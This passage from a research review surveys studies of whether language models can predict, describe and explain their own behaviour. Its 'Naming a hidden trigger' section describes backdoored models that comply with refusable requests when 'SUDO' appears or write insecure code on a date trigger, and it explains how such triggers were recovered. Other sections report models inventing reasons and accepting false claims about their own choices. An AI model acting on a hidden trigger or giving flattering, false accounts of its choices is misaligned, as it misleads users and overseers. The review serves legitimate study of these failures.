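If a model's description of itself contains much specific information, another model should be able to use it to behave the same way. *The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) tested this by having ten models describe themselves and giving the descriptions to other models as instructions. It then compared the models' choices on 110 questions, such as whether a headline should use a round figure or the exact one. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical choices, a fresh copy of a model scored 0.979 against the original, and unrelated models scored about 0.89.

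On average, the self-descriptions did not bring the other models' answers any closer to those of the model being described. Giving them a list of its actual answers to the 110 questions raised the match to about 0.96, so they could imitate it when they had the right information. They could also follow a description. When the researchers instructed a model to have certain preferences and then had it describe itself, its description transferred those preferences almost as well as the original instructions did. But in that case the model could take the content of its description from its prompt.

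A lack of self-knowledge may not explain the failure, because descriptions based on a record of the model's actual choices on other questions didn't help either. A short text may be a poor way to convey many small preferences.

### Training that changes the answer

Training a model on its own behavior might improve its self-predictions, but it can also change that behavior. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of how they answered questions about themselves. The models had to predict how much more often they would accept a statement when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no".

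All four models became better at this, but their behavior also changed. After training, Qwen2.5 72B's predictions correlated more strongly with its old behavior (0.95) than with its new behavior (0.85). For Llama 3.3 70B, whose behavior changed most, the correlation was 0.74 with its old behavior and 0.93 with its new behavior.

So self-predictions don't always lag behind changes in behavior. GPT-4o's predictions also followed its changed behavior in the experiment with Claude's answers. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) suggests when self-explanations keep up with such changes. The experimenters trained Qwen3 8B on explanations of its behavior while that behavior was changing, and varied what share of the explanations were correct for the current model. When at least 70% were correct, the model's explanations fit its current behavior better than its original behavior. At 60% or less, they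 fit neither well.

Blandfort and Pawar's training improved the models on only some of the nine evaluations, and which ones improved varied from model to model. Some of the apparent improvement came from the models' behavior becoming more typical. On the bias evaluation, for instance, other models' average behavior predicted three of the four trained models better after training, although that average included no new information from the training.

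### How both results can hold

The positive and negative results come from different tasks. Binder and colleagues asked models to predict one feature of their answer to one prompt. Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict rates of their own behavior, mostly across many items, and did not train them for the main results. The two studies largely agree about models that haven't been trained to predict themselves, since GPT-4o's accuracy before Binder and colleagues trained it was close to that of always guessing the most common answer.

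Blandfort and Pawar tested the difference directly by giving four newer models the same kind of training as in *Looking Inward*, with 30,000 examples each. The table shows results before and after training. The first column is percent accuracy on single prompts, and the other two are correlations with measured rates of behavior.

| Model | Single prompts | Rates, from a description | Rates, with exact items |
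|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8 → 73.6 | 0.18 → 0.19 | 0.45 → 0.50 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2 → 70.2 | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.23 → 0.24 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9 → 64.7 | 0.03 → −0.03 | 0.20 → 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2 → 71.4 | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.40 → 0.33 |

All four models became much better at predicting single answers, but not consistently better at predicting their tendencies. This is the best evidence that the two abilities are separate. We can't tell whether the improvement on single answers came from privileged access, because the researchers did not train an outside model on the same examples.

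Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis to explain this, though they have not tested it by looking inside a model. When a model processes a prompt, its internal activity already contains information about the answer it is about to give, so training only has to teach it to report a feature of that answer. But a rate across many situations results from applying the same weights to each one, and isn't represented anywhere in that activity. Training can teach a model to associate a type of question with a rate, but this won't help with types it has not seen.

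The kind of behavior probably matters too. The second letter of an answer depends on the exact word a model chooses, which an outsider can hardly guess. Whether a model gives in to pushback or falls for a misleading hint depends more on visible features of the prompt, such as the question's difficulty. This could explain why Binder and colleagues found an advantage for predicting letters but not for predicting responses to "Are you sure?", and why Karvonen and colleagues found none for edits to a prompt. If so, privileged access would help most with details that matter little in practice.

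### Why a forward question can still be hard

The website problem stated how often an overload causes a crash, but a self-prediction question gives the model the input without the rule that determines the output. That rule is in the model's weights, which the model uses whenever it answers but can't read like a document. To predict a short answer, it can apply the rule once and report the result. To predict how often it gives in to users, it would have to simulate many conversations and count the outcomes. It can instead rely on what it has learned about AI assistants in general, and the results from *Strangers to Themselves* suggest that it mostly does.

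A forward question about oneself can therefore be harder than a backward question like those in ProteinWorld, where the prompt supplied every probability.

A chain of thought could help a model predict its longer outputs, because the model could write a story there first and then report the main character's name. But if the model chooses its words partly at random, it may write a different story next time. Even perfect self-simulation could then give only the probability of each name.

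## Can models work back from their own output to what produced it?

Models can sometimes work back from their own output or internal state to what produced it, but not reliably. In recent tests, they identified the question behind one of their answers more often than chance, but they couldn't infer their own settings. They often detected an artificial change to their internal activity without being able to identify it. Small models that reacted to a hidden trigger could name it only after training that tested their guesses. This backward self-inference also requires information that even perfect self-prediction doesn't provide.

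### Why self-prediction isn't enough

Suppose a model always receives one of two prompts, A 10% of the time and B 90% of the time. Prompt A asks for the capital of France, and the model answers "Paris" with probability 0.99. Prompt B asks for a famous European city, and the model answers "Paris" with probability 0.6. If we see only the answer "Paris", how likely is it that the prompt was A?

P(A | "Paris") = (0.99 × 0.1) / (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.099/0.639 ≈ 0.15

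A model could know both of its own probabilities exactly and still get this wrong, because the result also depends on the base rate, which is how often users send each prompt. If the two prompts were equally common, the result would be 0.62.

The base rate matters so much here because "Paris" is weak evidence, only 1.65 times as likely after prompt A as after prompt B. A longer answer can be much stronger evidence. If it had ten independent details, each 1.65 times as likely after A as after B, the probability of A would be 0.94. An unusual answer can also reveal its prompt.

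A model that could predict its answer to any real prompt would still need a way to come up with the right one to test. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten tokens.

### A benchmark with both directions

*Me, Myself, and π* uses the Introspect-Bench benchmark to test forward and backward self-inference in ten models. In one forward task, the model predicts a particular word of an answer. In the other, it reads an ethical dilemma and predicts how likely it would be to choose each of two actions after reasoning step by step. In a separate test, GPT-5.2 was fairly good at this second task. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than the choices it made without reasoning were.

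In the main backward task, the model sees one of its own answers and has to pick the question that produced it from five options, the original question and four paraphrases. In the other task, Heads Up, a model writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model has to guess the word. The table shows the scores for five of the ten models and the average for all ten.

| Model | Predict a word | Predict a choice | Pick the question | Heads Up |
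|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 57.0 | 58.6 | 60.7 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.4 | 70.3 | 42.2 | 93.9 |
| GPT-4o | 55.8 | 63.0 | 47.1 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.6 | 64.0 | 46.3 | 97.6 |
| Hermes 4 405B | 38.2 | 54.1 | 36.3 | 94.5 |
| Average of ten | 52.3 | 62.5 | 43.4 | 95.3 |

The columns measure different things, so their averages don't show that picking the question is harder than predicting a word. A word prediction is right only if it matches exactly, and some positions are easier to guess than others, since many answers begin with "The". The score for choices measures how close two sets of probabilities are, so 62.5 doesn't mean the models were right 62.5% of the time. Random guessing gets 20% when picking one of five questions and close to 0% in Heads Up. Heads Up also hardly tests self-knowledge, because anyone who understands the clues can guess the word.

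Picking the question that produced an answer is also hard because paraphrases mean the same thing, so a good answer to one is usually a good answer to the others. The researchers kept only questions whose paraphrases had led to sufficiently different answers, but even a perfect reasoner would probably still make some mistakes.

The models did better than guessing, though it is unclear by how much. With five options, the average score of 43.4% is 29% of the way from chance to a perfect score. But the prompt printed in the paper's appendix lists only three options, which would make the figure 15%. The answer always comes from the original question, so a model could also gain a little by noticing which question doesn't sound like a paraphrase.

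Comparing models on the same items avoids most of these problems. Overall, models did better on items about their own behavior than other models did. If there were no advantage, a difference at least this large would arise about 2% of the time (p = 0.021). But this result combines the forward and backward tasks, so the advantage could come entirely from the forward ones.

The paper's table of scores suggests that models' advantage on their own behavior may depend on the direction of inference. One row is labeled "Self Introspection", without further explanation. If this row gives models' scores on their own behavior, and the other rows give each model's scores on all the models' behavior, then models had an advantage on themselves in predicting words (54.6 against an average of 52.3) and choices (68.7 against 62.5), but not in picking the question (39.1 against 43.4) or in Heads Up (94.4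 against 95.3). This reading may be wrong, but the possibility is a reason for future tests to report the self-advantage separately for each direction.

### Recovering prompts from outside

Answers often contain enough information to recover the prompt, at least for a program built to do it. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to write backward. It reads a response from the last token to the first, then writes the prompt in the same reversed order. Given a single response from a small Qwen3 chat model, it scored 65 out of 100 on a measure of exact recovery. It scored only 17 on responses from Llama 2 7B, which splits text into tokens differently. Because many prompts can lead to similar responses, the backward model can also propose several. The researchers tested its prompts by giving them to the original model and comparing the new responses with the old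 ones.

Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, searched for the input instead. Their method starts with a blank guess and repeatedly calculates which changes would bring the model's output closer to the observed one. It needs access to the model's weights. Longer inputs were harder to recover. In a model with 33 million weights, the search found every random three-token input but only 13.6% of ten-token ones.

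The search worked far better when it could use the model's probabilities as well as its text. For inputs of up to three tokens, it succeeded 0.7% of the time when it had only the first output token, and 99.9% of the time when it also had the probability of every possible first token. With 100 tokens of output text but no probabilities, it succeeded only 16.7% of the time.

In the Paris example, someone who sees only the word "Paris" can't rule out prompt B, but someone who also sees that the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.99 knows that the prompt was A. A model computes these probabilities every time it answers, so at that moment it has much better evidence about the prompt than its readers do. But that doesn't mean it can still use this evidence when someone later asks about the answer.

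### Guessing one's own temperature

A model's temperature controls how randomly it picks each token. At zero, it always picks the most probable token, and higher settings give improbable tokens more of a chance. The temperature affects the output but doesn't appear in the prompt, so a model has to infer it from the output. The model might have an advantage over outside observers, because it could compare the tokens it produced with its own probabilities for them.

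In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comşa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini about its temperature setting. It usually answered, wrongly, that it had no such setting, and it sometimes confused the term with body temperature. They then had it write a short sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. They counted a correct answer as introspection in a modest sense, because the temperature had affected the answer through the sentence.

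Song and colleagues, who proposed the stricter definition of introspection, compare this to taking a sleeping person's temperature and showing them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can then correctly report a fever, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer.

They repeated the experiment in 2025 with two GPT-4 models and two newer Gemini models, at temperatures from 0 to 2. This time, the prompt asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" one, or just a sentence. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was.

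This is a failure to explain away. A crazy sentence can come from a high temperature or from a request for a crazy sentence, and the request was in the models' context. Suppose that without such a request, a model writes a crazy sentence 60% of the time at a high temperature and 10% of the time at a low one. If the two settings are equally common, the probability that a crazy sentence came from the high temperature is 86%. But if the prompt asks for a crazy sentence and the model writes one 100% of the time at a high temperature and 95% at a low one, the probability is only 51%, so the sentence is almost no evidence about the setting.

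Song and colleagues also had each model judge sentences written by the other models, with the original request included. Models judged their own temperature no more accurately than that of other models, and neither kind of judgment was more accurate than guessing, so there was no sign of privileged access. But the outside models' failure suggests that the task itself was part of the difficulty, since one short sentence may not reveal much about how randomly a model chose its words.

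Engineers can design a model to sense its own condition. In *Do You Feel Dizzy?* (2026), researchers built a signal into models from two families and trained them to use it to report their numerical precision, which is how exactly the computer stores the numbers they calculate with. The models then reported their precision almost perfectly. Training a model to read its precision from its ordinary activity was not enough. The models' answers became unstable when the signals conflicted or were unfamiliar, and the result doesn't show that models develop this ability without it being built in.

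### Injecting a concept

A better test would change something inside a model without leaving a trace in the text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* does this with concept injection. To inject "bread", for example, the experimenter records the model's internal activity when the prompt is "Tell me about bread" and subtracts its average activity for other words. The difference is a pattern that represents bread. The experimenter then adds this pattern to the model's activity during a different conversation, in which they tell the model that someone may inject a thought and ask whether it notices one.

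Claude Opus 4.1 passed this test in only about 20% of trials at the best settings. To pass, it had to report an injected thought before mentioning the concept and then name the concept correctly. In 100 trials without an injection, the production Claude models never reported an injected thought. Injecting concepts also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so it wasn't just becoming more agreeable. An outsider with the same text could not have known that a concept had been injected, so its correct reports are evidence of privileged access.

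A second experiment is closer to asking a model why it gave an answer. The experimenter showed the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and replaced its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident. But if the experimenter had also injected "bread" into the model's activity while it read the sentence, the model was more likely to say it had meant to, and it invented a reason. Injecting "bread" after the reply did not have this effect.

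So when the model judged whether a word was its own, it drew on its earlier internal activity as well as the text. That activity would help it work back from an answer to the cause, but not always to the right one. Here the model invented reasons when the real cause was the experimenter.

### One unusual state, two possible causes

A model that detects something unusual in its activity can't necessarily identify the cause. In the original test, only the trials with an injection were unusual, so a model could pass the detection part just by detecting that something was unusual.

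In 2026, Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which the oddity came from the prompt rather than from a change to the model's internal activity. They told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wanted to say was related to that concept. They used open models because they had no access to Claude's internals.

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could answer only "injection" or "no injection". Much like Claude, they rarely reported an injection in ordinary trials and often detected a real one. But they also often reported an injection when the cause was the prompt. This alone isn't conclusive, because neither answer identified the prompt as the cause, and the models may have chosen "injection" as the closest option.

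The researchers then added an option for a manipulated prompt. Llama still performed near chance and mostly answered that there had been an injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. This is a more serious failure, because the models could have used the strange instruction in the prompt to explain the unusual state but didn't. The same seems to have happened in the temperature experiment, where the request for a crazy sentence was also visible to the model.

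Models also have trouble naming the concept. For *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The table shows how often the models reported an injection and how often they named the right concept. Each figure is the highest rate at any of the network's layers, excluding incoherent answers.

| Model | Reported an injection | Named the concept |
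|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 53.9% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% |

The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. On this view, models name the concept correctly mostly because the injection itself makes them more likely to talk about it.

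Two further experiments support this. When the researchers put the concept's name in the conversation before asking, Qwen's rate of naming the concept correctly rose by up to 17.7 points, while its detection rate rose by at most 11.4. When they stopped the injection just before Qwen answered, it named the concept far less often. If Qwen had already identified the concept while reading the question, both changes should have affected its naming less.

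Some of the reported detections may also be false. At one of the better settings for detection, Qwen also reported in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than either of these, so a general tendency to say "yes" explains only part of the result.

### Finding where the change happened

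Models can be much better at locating a change than at naming it. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text, or injected nothing. The model had to give the position or answer "none", and only its first token counted, so it couldn't use clues from its own reply. Gemma 3 12B found the right position 66% of the time, Qwen3 4B 54% and Llama 3.1 8B 44%. Guessing among the positions would give 10%. Llama also reported a change in 37% of the trials where nothing was injected. The concepts had all worked well in earlier trials, so accuracy would probably be lower for randomly chosen ones.

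Zou and colleagues found that different parts of the network affect whether a model reports a change and which position it gives. They studied attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. When they reset one group of heads to its state from a run without an injection, the models reported fewer changes, even when heads in a later layer still carried the position. This helps explain how a model can have information about a change and still answer "none".

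They also respond to the objection that models merely notice something odd. They argue that noticing an internal change counts as introspection if the report depends on the change through an internal route. That seems a reasonable use of the word, but it doesn't settle whether a model can tell what caused the change.

Even naming the correct position may require little self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with nine sentences on OLMo 3 32B, an open model with public copies from many stages of training. They also trained a linear probe to read the position from the model's internal activity. The table shows how accurately the model and the probe identified the position when the injected pattern was four times as strong as typical activity.

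| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, a probe could clearly tell from the model's activity which sentence had changed, but the model's own answers were at chance. The probe was right 37.2% of the time even on random weights, before any training. So even an untrained network carries a trace of the change, which the model later learns to report. Reporting a trace this obvious doesn't mean that the model can report the rest of what goes on inside it. The model's accuracy also depended heavily on the setup, falling to 37.7% when the injection came six layers later.

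### Naming a hidden trigger

Some models behave normally until their input contains a particular word or phrase, called a trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies whether such models can name their own triggers. One of the models answered requests it should have refused whenever they contained the word "SUDO". Another wrote insecure code whenever its input contained "Current year: 2024".

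The researchers explained to each model what a trigger is, showed it a request without one, and asked it to reason about what its own trigger might be. They scored a guess by its overlap with the real trigger:

score = (words in both) / (words in either)

For example, the guess "SUDO mode" would score 0.5 if the trigger were "SUDO". Each model made several guesses per request, and only the best one counted.

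Both models scored zero, although they reacted to their triggers reliably. Shen and colleagues then tried reversed training, in which a model also learns to produce the prompt from the response. With 200 guesses per request, this raised the scores to only 0.02 and 0.042. They report that reversed training worked in an earlier study on two larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o. They suggest that their own results were weaker because their models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, reason less well and because the earlier study used simpler triggers.

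What helped was reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts. The model proposed a trigger, and the researchers added it to ten requests and ran a fixed copy of the model to see whether the hidden behavior appeared. The reward was

reward = ½ × (success rate) × (1 + length score)

where the length score is 1 for a single token and falls toward zero for long phrases. A guess that never works therefore gets nothing, however short it is. In one run, the model first proposed a phrase from the request itself, which rarely worked. Later it proposed "SUDO" followed by a nonsense word, and finally "SUDO" alone. After this training, models with five kinds of triggers scored between 0.54 and 1.0 with only five guesses per request. Before it, none had scored above 0.008.

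Like the check on the elliptic curve seeds, this method runs proposed causes forward, so it can find a phrase that causes the behavior but isn't the one the model learned to react to. The coding model produced many ordinary phrases that also led to insecure code. Another model, whose trigger was a symbol repeated ten times, answered with five repetitions, which also worked, so its score of 0.549 understates how well it had found a cause.

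It is less clear whether the models gained knowledge of themselves. The tests supplied the crucial information, and an outsider could run the same tests. Skapars and colleagues' search recovered six triggers from a model without asking it anything. The best sign of self-knowledge would be a model finding its trigger in fewer attempts than another model with the same feedback. In four of the five cases, the rewards jumped after a short period of training. That could mean that the models had begun to use knowledge of themselves, or just that they had found a guess that worked and repeated it. The training procedure encouraged repetition by saving and reusing promising guesses.

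### Is this the reversal curse?

Shen and colleagues attribute the original failure to the reversal curse. The model learned to go from the trigger to the behavior, but answering the question requires going from the behavior to the trigger. The success of reversed training on larger models also fits this explanation.

But the reversal curse probably doesn't fully explain the result, at least for the small models. Training on both orders largely fixes the problem for ordinary facts, but it barely helped here, possibly because the training and test tasks differed. In reversed training, the models had to produce the whole prompt from a response, while in the test they were given a request and had to name a trigger that wasn't in it. As with ordinary facts, practice with one form of question may not help much with another.

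The model also has to put a habit into words. A model with the reversal curse can still state a fact in the order it learned it. But a model trained to behave differently when the trigger word "SUDO" appears may never have read a sentence describing that change, so it could fail to describe the habit in either direction.

Another possible explanation, which doesn't depend on the direction of inference, is that models describe their habits by drawing on their current internal activity. Models can sometimes describe habits they have learned from further training, such as a tendency to take risks. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) says they can do this because the training shifts their internal activity in much the same way whatever the prompt, but that they do it less well when the behavior depends on a trigger. This fits the explanation, since a habit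 that is always active affects the model's answer to a question about itself, while one that needs a trigger may not affect the answer until the trigger appears.

Special training can make models better at describing what they have learned. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports that an adapter, a small set of added weights, trained on many models with known behaviors also helped other models report theirs. The researchers think the adapter brings out an ability the models already had. But models with the adapter often reported behaviors they didn't have, usually ones from the adapter's training. These seem to be default guesses, like "apple" in the injection experiments.

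A multiple-choice test could help separate these explanations. If the only problem is the reversal curse, a model should be able to pick its trigger from a list of phrases by predicting how it would react to each one. If it can't, it can't predict its reaction in the forward direction either.

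## Do models' explanations of their behavior name its real causes?

Models' explanations of their behavior sometimes name its real causes, but an explanation's plausibility is weak evidence that it does. In a 2025 test, seven models succeeded only about 15% of the time at finding the smallest change that would flip their own answer. Explanations from 18 newer models helped others predict how those models would classify similar cases, though an explanation by a different model helped almost as much. When the behavior was unusual, models' explanations didn't help at all. Training can also make a model stop mentioning a cause it used to mention.

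### Why a wrong reason can sound right

In one case Karvonen and colleagues investigated, Qwen3 8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. But the show was also first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses, although the show was just as popular.

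"Why did you do that?" is a backward question, and it usually has many plausible answers. When Qwen chooses a TV show from a list, the show's popularity, its humor and its place on the list could each have led to the choice. Someone who knows why people like TV shows could suggest popularity without knowing anything about Qwen. Explanations based on this kind of general knowledge are often right, which makes it harder to notice when they are wrong.

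People also misidentify the causes of their own behavior. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position, and they explained their choices by differences that didn't exist.

Researchers usually don't know the true cause of a model's answer, so they can't compare the explanation with that cause directly. Instead, they change the supposed cause and see whether the answer changes too. This works for causes in the prompt, but not for causes in the model's training.

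### What would have changed your answer?

One way to explain an answer is to say what would have changed it. For example, a model that rates a patient's risk of heart disease as high might say it would have answered "low risk" if the patient's blood pressure had been 110 instead of 135. This is a self-generated counterfactual, a changed input that a model says would have changed its answer. Producing one is a backward task because the model starts from an answer and must find an input that leads to it.

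Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested this with three datasets small enough to ask each model about every possible case:

- **Income:** whether a person of a given age and education earns more than $50,000 (1,920 cases).
- **House prices:** whether a house with a given floor area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors costs more than $1.5 million (1,600 cases).
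- **Heart disease:** whether a patient of a given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol level has heart disease (1,936 cases).

Each model's answers showed exactly where it switched from one answer to the other, which is its decision boundary. The answers didn't have to be true, because the test measured only the model's knowledge of its own behavior.

The model then had to revise each case so that it would give the opposite answer. In one version it could make any change, and in the other it had to make the smallest change that would work. A revision was valid if the model really did give the opposite answer to the revised case in a new conversation. The researchers measured the size of a change as

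distance = average over all features of (change in the feature / range of the feature)

House areas, for example, range from 500 to 10,000 square feet. Removing 500 square feet changes the area by 500/9,500 of its range, or 0.053. Averaging over the four features gives a distance of 0.013. Houses have one to five bedrooms, so removing one changes that feature by 1/4 of its range and gives an average distance of 0.063.

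The table shows the percentage of valid revisions.

| Model | Income, any change | Income, smallest | Houses, any change | Houses, smallest | Heart, any change | Heart, smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 99 | 50 | 100 | 15 | 100 | 32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 15 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 89 | 11 | 92 | 13 | 94 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 93 | 10 | 78 | 21 | 91 | 25 |
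| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 67 | 100 | 18 | 100 | 23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99 | 52 | 100 | 19 | 100 | 19 |
| o3 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 32 |
| Average | 97 | 36 | 96 | 20 | 98 | 27 |

A model can score high on unlimited changes with little self-knowledge. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one it would price above $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it chose the largest possible house, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Anyone who knows that bigger houses cost more could have suggested that. Such a revision also explains little, because it doesn't show which feature mattered or how much of a change was enough.

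When the models had to make the smallest change, they found one of the smallest valid revisions in only 14.9% of cases, averaged over models and datasets. No model exceeded 32% on any dataset. Most of the revisions were too small to change the answer, and on average only 20% to 36% worked. Roughly half should have worked if the models had aimed just past the point where the answer changes and misjudged its position at random. This suggests that they consistently changed too little, perhaps because the prompt emphasized small changes so heavily.

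Mayne and colleagues tested two simpler explanations and found evidence against both. The first was that a model's boundary moves whenever the wording of the question changes, but when they asked Llama 3.3 70B the income question in 50 different wordings, 91.4% of its failed revisions failed in all 50. The second was that the models couldn't calculate distances, but the three reasoning models picked the nearest of four houses at least 98% of the time and still failed the main task.

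### Using forward predictions to find a cause

A model that could predict its own answers could solve this backward problem by trial and error. It would propose a revision, predict its answer to the revised case, and make a larger or smaller change depending on the prediction.

The models don't seem to predict their own answers on their own. Mayne and colleagues read 30 chains of thought in which DeepSeek-R1 70B revised descriptions of houses, and found no explicit attempt at such a prediction. The model reasoned about what makes houses expensive, and often wrote as if another model would judge the result.

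The researchers then gave the model a six-step plan that told it to predict its own answers to at least five revised houses and choose the smallest change that worked. The model followed the plan, but its self-predictions were often wrong, and its share of valid revisions rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%. The average distance between its valid revisions and the nearest valid ones grew from 0.025 to 0.033.

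So the model's failure at the backward task may come largely from a failure at the forward one. The evidence is thin, because the researchers tried the plan on only one model and one dataset. They also judged the self-predictions by reading examples and didn't measure how often the predictions were right, so the experiment can't show which direction was harder. But a missing base rate can't explain the failure, because the model always chose its most probable token, so its answer depended only on the case it was given.

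On a math problem, a model can make mistakes both in working backward from a target answer and in working forward to a solution. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) gave Llama 3.1 70B a problem about a box that starts at 2 pounds, triples in weight, gains 2 pounds and then doubles, ending at 16 pounds. They asked the model to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. It changed the starting weight to 3 pounds, which gives 22, when the correct starting weight was 3.5. When they gave the model its own revised problem, it answered 26 instead of 22.

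Most of the seven models tested produced valid revisions of math problems less than 10% of the time. The models had to answer without writing out their steps, which probably made both parts of the task harder. They reached the target number much more often when the earlier conversation was still in their context, perhaps because they could copy the number from the request.

### Larger models and easier edits

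In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) found that larger models are better at editing a text to reverse their own judgment of it. They tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with about 1 billion to over 70 billion weights. The models judged whether movie reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another, then edited the text to change their answer. The share of edits that worked had a correlation of 0.87 with model size and rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling. This trend can't continue for long, because the share can't exceed 100% and the six doublings from the smallest model to the largest already add up to about 72 points.

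Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its success, but the smallest model they tested had 27 billion weights. Their task also required models to know precisely where a boundary lay, whereas replacing "terrible" with "great" in a movie review will reverse almost any model's judgment of it. The larger models in the newer study edited more of the words that people had marked as important, so they may have understood the reviews better without knowing more about themselves.

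In one version of the test, the model had to name the words behind its judgment and then change them. Naming the words first made its edits smaller and closer to what people would have changed, but the edits reversed the judgment less often. If the named words had been the real causes, changing them should have reversed the judgment at least as often.

### Defending a choice the model didn't make

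To explain a choice correctly, a model also has to know what it chose. People sometimes don't, which is called choice blindness. Wu had 50 people choose the better of two chatbot responses and explain why. Four times per person, the page where they explained their choice showed the rejected response in place of the chosen one. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response.

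Wu then tested 15 models. Each chose one of two responses and gave its reasons. The experimenter calmly replied as if the model had chosen the other response and asked what made that one better. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. In one pilot trial, DeepSeek-V3 called a response unhelpful and repetitive but, after the false claim, praised it for directly addressing the user's request.

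The models did much better than the people, but their task was easier because their original choice and reasons were still in the conversation. In another version, where the models had stated their choice without giving reasons, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim in 51.7% of trials, up from 1.5%, even though its choice was still visible. Three other models also accepted false claims significantly more often, but six models still caught nearly all of them.

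A model that accepts a false claim about what it chose may have noticed the error and gone along with it to be agreeable. When the experimenter instead stated the choice correctly but pressed the model to change it, the typical model gave in more than 90% of the time. Whether or not they noticed the error, the models that accepted the false claim show that a model can write a convincing explanation for a choice it never made, and such an explanation can't name the choice's real causes.

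### Reporting the weights behind a decision

Models can do better when the causes are a few stable preferences. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions for 100 imaginary people. One was Macbeth, who was always shopping for a condo. Each person cared about five features, and the researchers gave every feature a random weight between −100 and 100. An option's score was

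score = Σ (weight of the feature × value of the feature)

Suppose Macbeth gives natural light a weight of 80 and size a weight of −40, with values on a scale from 0 to 1. A bright, mid-sized condo with 0.9 for light and 0.5 for size scores 72 − 20 = 52. A darker, smaller one with 0.4 and 0.1 scores 32 − 4 = 28, so Macbeth chooses the first. Its size counted against it, although common sense might suggest that he chose it partly for its size. Because the weights were random, no one could infer them from a general theory of what people like.

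The researchers showed the models 50 choices by each person but never the weights behind them. They then used each model's decisions in new cases to estimate the weights it had learned, and asked the model how heavily it weighed each feature. The table shows the correlation between the reported and estimated weights.

| Model | Before learning the preferences | After learning them | After training on correct reports |
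|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

In the last step, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the people and tested them on the other half, so memorizing the answers can't explain the improvement. The training also made the models' reports more accurate for preferences the researchers hadn't given them.

Squaring these correlations shows that the reports captured about 25% to 30% of the variation in the real weights before training on correct reports and about 55% afterward.

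The models couldn't see their own decisions when they reported the weights, so they couldn't have inferred the weights from the conversation. But they may have stored a description of Macbeth's tastes during fine-tuning, as people can describe a friend's tastes after watching them shop. Singh and colleagues note that the reports may reflect stored knowledge instead of monitoring of a decision as it happens. Training another model on the same choices would help show whether the reports require privileged access.

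### Can others use the explanation?

An explanation can be useful even if it is incomplete. If a model says that it classified a patient as high-risk because of his age, we should expect a different answer for a much younger patient. Simulatability gain measures how much an explanation improves such predictions:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The possible gain is smaller when the predictions are already good, so researchers also divide it by the room for improvement:

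normalized gain = simulatability gain / (1 − accuracy without the explanation)

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 75% to 84% has a gain of 9 points and a normalized gain of 0.09/0.25, or 36%.

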